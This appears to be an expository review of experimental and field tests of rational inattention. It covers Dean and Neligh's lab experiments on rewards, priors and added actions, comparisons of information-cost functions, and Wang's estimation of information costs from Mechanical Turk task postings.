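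### Four experiments on one model

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023) extended this approach to four experiments, each changing a different part of the problem. *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) gives sample sizes and choice frequencies. Subjects earned points that raised their chance of winning a prize. Expected utility is proportional to that chance, so risk aversion does not matter.

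In one experiment, subjects chose between a safe action, worth 50 points in both states, and an action b, worth 30 or 40 points in state 1 and 52 or 55 in state 2, depending on the treatment. In some rounds they could also choose c, worth 100 points in state 1 and nothing in state 2. If the states are equally likely and b is worth 40 points in state 1 and 55 in state 2, knowing the state is worth only 2.5 points without c, so subjects have little reason to study the screen. Adding c raises that value to 27.5 points, so subjects have more reason to look and may find that b is best.

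Among 28 subjects, adding c raised the probability of choosing b in state 2 from 28 to 56 per cent. In state 1, where b is the worst of the three, the probability rose only from 4.8 to 6.6 per cent, which could easily be chance. No random utility model can explain the rise in state 2. *Signal detection theory*, a model from psychology in which people respond optimally to a signal of fixed quality, can't explain it either, because if the signal does not change, a new action can only take choices away from the old ones. Each of the four treatments had just seven subjects, and in one of them the rise was small (from 51 to 60 per cent), so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled data. But the increase occurred in the state where rational inattention predicts it, and other explanations for an old option becoming more popular would not necessarily predict that.

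Another experiment repeated Caplin and Dean's test with 52 subjects and two equally likely states, varying the reward among 5, 40, 70 and 95 points. The last column of the table shows the λ at which the Shannon model would produce the average accuracy at each reward.

| Reward | Correct in state 1 | Correct in state 2 | Average | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 60% | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 76% | 66% | 71% | 45 |
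| 70 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 74 |
| 95 | 78% | 73% | 75.5% | 84 |

Average accuracy never falls as the reward rises, so the pooled data are consistent with some cost of information. Individually, 81 per cent of subjects did not significantly violate either general condition, 17 per cent violated only the condition on attention, and 2 per cent violated only the condition on actions. In an earlier draft, Dean and Neligh (2018) call this an undemanding setting for these tests, because a subject fails only by doing significantly worse when the reward is higher or by choosing the less likely state.

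The entropy cost fits much worse. A λ of 7 matches the average accuracy at 5 points but predicts accuracy above 99 per cent at 40 points, where subjects were right 71 per cent of the time. Pooling the data can exaggerate this failure. If some subjects find the screen easy and others find it hopeless, average accuracy rises slowly with the reward even when each person follows the Shannon model. Dean therefore used each subject's accuracy at the lowest reward to predict their accuracy at the highest. Of the 52 subjects, 44 per cent responded significantly less than predicted and 19 per cent significantly more. The choices of the other 37 per cent did not clearly conflict with the entropy cost.

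These results and those of Caplin and Dean should not count as two independent findings. Dean and Neligh say in the 2018 draft that their experiments are similar to those in two unpublished papers by Caplin and Dean, and that their paper replaces the parts in common. The two reward experiments differ in their payment schemes and number of subjects, but they use the same task and Dean is an author of both. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people respond weakly to rewards when they judge balls on a screen.

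The two experiments also give different estimates of how weak the response is. The best-fitting value of ρ was 7 in the first and 13.4 in the second. If ρ described a stable feature of attention, it should have been about the same in both.

A third experiment varied the prior probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.85. Its 54 subjects earned 10 points for choosing the action that matched the state. The posteriors in the table follow from the choice frequencies by Bayes' rule.

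| Prior on state 1 | Chose a in state 1 | Chose a in state 2 | Posterior on state 1 after a | Posterior on state 1 after b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 77% | 29% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 88% | 38% | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 40% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 91% | 51% | 0.91 | 0.51 |

Action b pays off only in state 2, so choosing it makes sense only if the posterior on state 1 is at most one half. Subjects met this requirement on average until the prior reached 0.85, where they were on the borderline. At that prior, 11 per cent of individuals violated it significantly, compared with no more than 2 per cent at the other priors. Dean and Neligh therefore find little sign of *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to ignore prior probabilities.

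The same data test whether posteriors stay the same when the prior changes, as predicted while a subject is still learning. The average posterior after a rises from 0.73 to 0.91, but this doesn't clearly contradict the prediction, because subjects who stop learning pull the average up towards the prior.

Dean therefore looked at individuals, using each subject's posterior at even odds as their threshold. The model predicts that subjects never choose b once the prior is above their threshold. Among subjects whose threshold was below the prior, 33, 46 and 41 per cent never chose b at priors of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85 respectively, compared with 3, 10 and 14 per cent of those whose threshold was above it. The threshold clearly matters, but more than half of the subjects who should have stopped looking at the screen still chose b at least once. The test is strict, since a single careless click in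 50 rounds is enough to put a subject in this group.

In the last experiment, the number of red balls could take many equally likely values. One action paid 10 points if at most 50 balls were red, and the other paid 10 points if more were. Under the entropy cost, accuracy should not depend on how far the number is from 50, because all states on the same side of the cutoff have the same payoffs. Subjects were more accurate when the number was further from 50 (p < 0.001 for the correlation).

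This failure depends partly on the display. Dean and Neligh (2017), in an even earlier draft, describe a version in which subjects had to recognise letters, which have no natural order as 49, 50 and 51 balls do. In that version, the entropy cost's prediction was a reasonable approximation.

### Which cost fits best

Dean compares several cost functions using data from the experiments with changing rewards and with many states. Some add neighbourhoods, which make adjacent states harder to tell apart. Some also replace the entropy cost with either a power of mutual information or the family with parameter ρ. The table gives the Akaike criterion for each, where lower is better.

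| Cost | Changing rewards | Many states | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Entropy with neighbourhoods | 372 | 313 | 722 |
| Power of mutual information, with neighbourhoods | 41 | 315 | 423 |
| Family with parameter ρ, with neighbourhoods | 42 | 315 | 397 |

Neighbourhoods make no difference in the reward experiment because it has only two states, and a more flexible response to rewards makes no difference in the experiment with many states because the reward there never changes. Only a cost function with both features fits both experiments.

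The data are much less informative about which flexible cost function is right. A power of mutual information and the ρ family fit the reward experiment equally well, although only the ρ family is posterior-separable. The ρ family fits the combined data better, but those data come from one kind of task.

Dewan and Neligh (2020) asked subjects to count dots for rewards that varied in small steps. If looking carefully had a fixed cost, accuracy would jump at some reward, while under the entropy cost it would rise smoothly. Many closely spaced rewards let researchers distinguish these patterns for a single person, whereas experiments with only four rewards cannot show how accuracy changes between those rewards.

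Dean and Neligh also point to a market experiment by Sandro Ambuehl and co-authors (2018), which supported two implications of the Shannon model other than the two that failed in the experiment with balls. The consumption experiment by Civelli, Deck and colleagues, in *Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, also largely supported the theory. Subjects decided how much to consume without knowing their income, but could put effort into getting signals about it. Their choices were random in the way the theory predicts and responded to incentives.

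### Do people know what attention costs them?

All of these tests check whether some cost of information could explain a person's choices. Rational inattention also assumes that people know this cost when they decide how much attention to give a task. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* by asking people what they would pay to make a task easier.

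In theory, if someone chooses attention optimally, raising the reward by a small amount raises their net payoff by that amount times their accuracy. Suppose an aid would raise accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent. Each extra dollar of reward is then worth about 80 cents with the aid and 60 cents without it, so the person should be willing to pay about 20 cents more for the aid. This holds for any cost of attention, as long as the person knows that cost.

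In all the experiments by Bronchetti and colleagues, people would pay more for an easier task when the reward was higher, but the increase was too small. Practice and feedback did not necessarily correct this. People may be unsure how much effort attention will take, or systematically wrong about it. A subject who misjudges the effort could still pass the tests on ball-counting data, which require only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

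Experience may help in some settings. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of moves from online chess, where thinking longer improves the current move but leaves less time for later ones. An optimal player thinks until the two effects balance. Highly skilled players did so, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players of all kinds had more trouble when time was short. Howard did not need to assume an entropy cost, because the clock determines what players give up by thinking longer.

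Games require players to predict each other's attention as well as choose their own. A laboratory game by Spurlino varied the difficulty of the attention task separately for each player and their opponent. Players were much less strategic than the theory assumes, mainly because they found it hard to predict what their opponent would know. This is a problem for the coordination and bargaining models above, in which each side has to anticipate exactly how well the other is informed.

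A field experiment by Vojtěch Bartoš and co-authors (2016) tested a prediction of rational inattention about discrimination. As Dean explains the theory, attention is most valuable when the decision is close. An employer who would reject the average applicant from any group has least reason to read applications from a group they think poorly of, because those applicants are furthest from being hired. A landlord who would accept the average applicant should look hardest at the group they think poorly of. Both ways of allocating attention hurt that group. Dean and Neligh report that the results supported rational inattention in both labour and housing markets. A simple dislike of reading about some groups would not explain why the two markets should show opposite patterns of attention.

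### Separating λ from tastes

Estimating λ is easy in the laboratory because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In a market, the payoffs are also unknown, and choices depend only on the ratio of payoffs to λ. Estimating λ separately from payoffs therefore requires a common scale and something that changes the cost of information without changing the value of the options.

Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, illustrates this with a worker deciding whether to take a short online task. The payoff from taking it is α + δz + Ω, and the payoff from declining is zero. The worker knows z, which depends on the wage. Ω is how well the task suits the worker, who can learn this only with effort. The analyst never observes Ω. To fix the scale, Wang sets the mean of Ω to 0 and its variance to 1, so λ is measured in standard deviations of Ω.

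As z rises, the share of workers who take the task rises from 0 to 1, like a cumulative probability. Wang treats this share as the distribution of a *switch point*, the value of z at which a worker starts to accept. If information is free, each worker switches exactly where the task becomes worth taking, so the switch points vary as much as Ω does, with variance 1/δ². If information is costly, workers know less about their own Ω and rely more on the wage, which is the same for everyone, so they switch at more similar wages.

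For example, suppose α is 0, δ is 1, and Ω is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With free information, half the workers switch at −1 and half at 1, so the variance of the switch points is 1. With λ at 0.5, nobody takes the task when z is below −0.66, everybody does when z is above 0.66, and the variance falls to about 0.22.

Wang derives an exact relation between the two. Let V be the variance of the switch points and C their covariance with the log odds of taking the task at that point. Then

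δ²V + 2δλC = 1.

In the example, C is about 0.78, and the equation gives λ = (1 − 0.22)/(2 × 0.78) = 0.5. An analyst can calculate V and C from the choice probabilities, but the equation has two unknowns, δ and λ. Wang therefore needs groups of tasks with different information costs, including some groups in which information is almost free. Those groups have the largest variance, which gives δ. The equation then gives λ for every other group. The choice probabilities also give the distribution of Ω.

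Wang assumes that the worker's prior equals the true distribution of Ω, so it needs no separate estimate. If workers were too optimistic about how well tasks would suit them, this mistake would distort the estimates of tastes or λ. Wang describes two other approaches to priors. Moyu Liao estimates beliefs about shocks that affect a whole market, assuming that people already know their own tastes. Joonhwi Joo (2023) leaves the prior unspecified and uses retail promotions that inform shoppers about a product without changing its value to them.

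### Why zero choice probabilities cause trouble

The Shannon model predicts that people never take some actions, and observing that an action is never taken provides little information about λ. A weight of zero satisfies the logit formula for any payoffs and any positive λ, so the analyst learns only that the action satisfies the inequality for untaken actions. In the online task example, a z of −0.7 and a z of −5 both lead to a share of zero.

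A task that nobody takes in the data may also have a small positive probability of being chosen. If 200 workers see a task and each would take it with probability 0.005, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody does. An ordinary logit never predicts a probability of exactly zero, so its users have to attribute such cases to chance. In the Shannon model, the true probability could be either zero or small but positive, and the two possibilities imply different responses to a slight wage increase.

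Wang's confidence intervals leave out markets in which the observed share is close to 0 or 1. But zero shares help with the theory when there are many options, because if payoffs change until only one task and the option of declining remain in the consideration set, the problem has two actions and the equation above applies to each task in turn.

### Estimates from online work, shopping and airlines

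Wang applies the method to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for small payments. The data cover 137 postings from the summer of 2017, in 35 groups. Each group consists of similar tasks from one requester at varying wages. Wang sorts the postings by whether the requester describes exactly what to do and how much work it involves, since a vague description should make it harder for workers to judge whether the task suits them.

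| What the description specifies | Postings | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Task and amount of work | 29 | 0.0033 |
| Task only | 83 | 0.0164 |
| Amount of work only | 9 | 0.0079 |
| Neither | 16 | 0.0134 |

The cost of information is lowest where the task description is most complete. In the estimated model, the average probability of taking a task is 2.6 per cent, which would rise to 8.9 per cent if information costs were halved and 12.9 per cent if information were free. Doubling the wage raises this probability by 22 per cent at the estimated costs but by only 2.6 per cent when information is free, because most workers suited to the task would already have taken it.

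None of these estimates is precise. All four 95 per cent intervals for λ include zero, and the interval for postings that specify only the task runs from 0 to 0.60. Free information could have an effect between a fall of 4 percentage points and a rise of 15. The wage coefficient δ is 0.0017, with an interval from almost zero to 1.27. Taken literally, the point estimates imply that a nat of information about a posting that specifies only the task costs a worker as much as dividing the wage by more than 10,000. This is hard to believe, and suggests that the wages in the sample are of little use for estimating how much workers value money. Wang also had to assume that the number of people who saw each posting was twenty times the number of assignments on offer.

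Marketing researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing the choices themselves. In the model of Turlo and colleagues, people see some attributes of a product at a glance but need effort to learn others. In their example, a car's list price is easy to see, but it takes effort to learn whether a discount applies to that car. The researcher decides how often the discount applies, so the prior is known.

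Comparing how buyers respond to the two parts of the price separates attention from tastes, since a dollar is worth the same in both. Suppose a buyer with λ = 0.5 would gain 0.5 from a car with the discount and lose 0.5 without it, and the two cases are equally likely. The discount is worth 1 and raises the log odds of buying by 2. Cutting the list price by only 0.1 raises the log odds by about 1, because the buyer knows about the cut and changes what to look for. An ordinary logit would imply that buyers value a dollar off the list price about five times as much as a dollar of discount. Rational inattention explains both responses with one taste for money and one λ. Turlo and colleagues show that their method recovers the parameters from simulated choices, but they do not apply it to real buyers.

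In games, researchers must also separate tastes and attention from the effect of competitors. Jeong does this with variables that affect one firm's profit but not its rival's. A change in such a variable affects the rival's behaviour only by changing how likely the firm is to enter the market. Applied to US airlines, the method gives negative baseline profits, so an airline would not enter a route without some evidence that the route is good. Low-cost carriers acquire less information than other airlines and spend less on it in total. This need not mean that information is cheaper or more expensive for them, because an airline also learns less when it has less to gain from a correct decision.

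### Can λ explain anything?

In a single problem with two equally likely states, λ is simply a name for whatever makes choices noisy. Any accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent corresponds to some λ, so fitting one doesn't show that the noise comes from a cost of information. A subject who clicks at random a third of the time would also appear to have such a cost.

The objection is much weaker when the same λ has to fit several problems. The laboratory tests rejected the entropy cost because λ could not account for the errors. To fit them, λ would have had to increase twelvefold between rewards of 5 and 95 points, and no value of λ predicts that people are more accurate when the majority is larger. Random clicking also cannot explain why adding a new action doubled the use of an old one in the state where the old one was best.

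Allowing any cost function brings back some of the sceptic's worry. In their 2017 draft, Dean and Neligh acknowledge that the cost function is then essentially a free parameter with very many dimensions. When only the reward changes, almost any behaviour fits the model as long as accuracy does not fall as the reward rises. The cost can also differ between priors in any way, so unless the theory restricts it further, changing the prior tests only whether people use their information well. Most of the support for the general model comes from the experiment with an added action, which rules out fixed attention whatever the cost function.

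The objection is stronger for field data, because the analyst does not observe the state and so cannot calculate revealed posteriors. Wang's results show how much can also depend on assumptions about tastes. With a flexible distribution of Ω, the estimates imply that information costs keep most suitable workers away. When Wang instead uses the Cardell distribution, a standard family that Zach Brown and Jihye Jeon used in a 2024 study of insurance, the same choices by the same workers give an estimated λ of zero for all four kinds of posting, which implies that there are no information costs. The flexible version fits better, but Wang does not formally test one against the other.

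A variable that shifts only the cost of information is the best protection, but such variables are hard to find. Wang's method requires Ω to have the same distribution for clear and vague descriptions. But vague postings may also cover a wider range of work, from very easy to very tedious. Their switch points would then vary more for reasons unrelated to attention, and the estimated λ would be too low. Promotions like those in Joo's study provide more convincing evidence if shoppers get no pleasure from the advertising itself.

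Another response is to give up estimating λ. Cristina Gualdani and Shruti Sinha (2024) allow people to have any information and work out which tastes and priors could produce the observed choices. This gives a range of answers instead of a single number. An analyst who also assumes an entropy cost can compare the resulting estimate with this range. If the range is wide, the estimate's precision comes mostly from the cost assumption.
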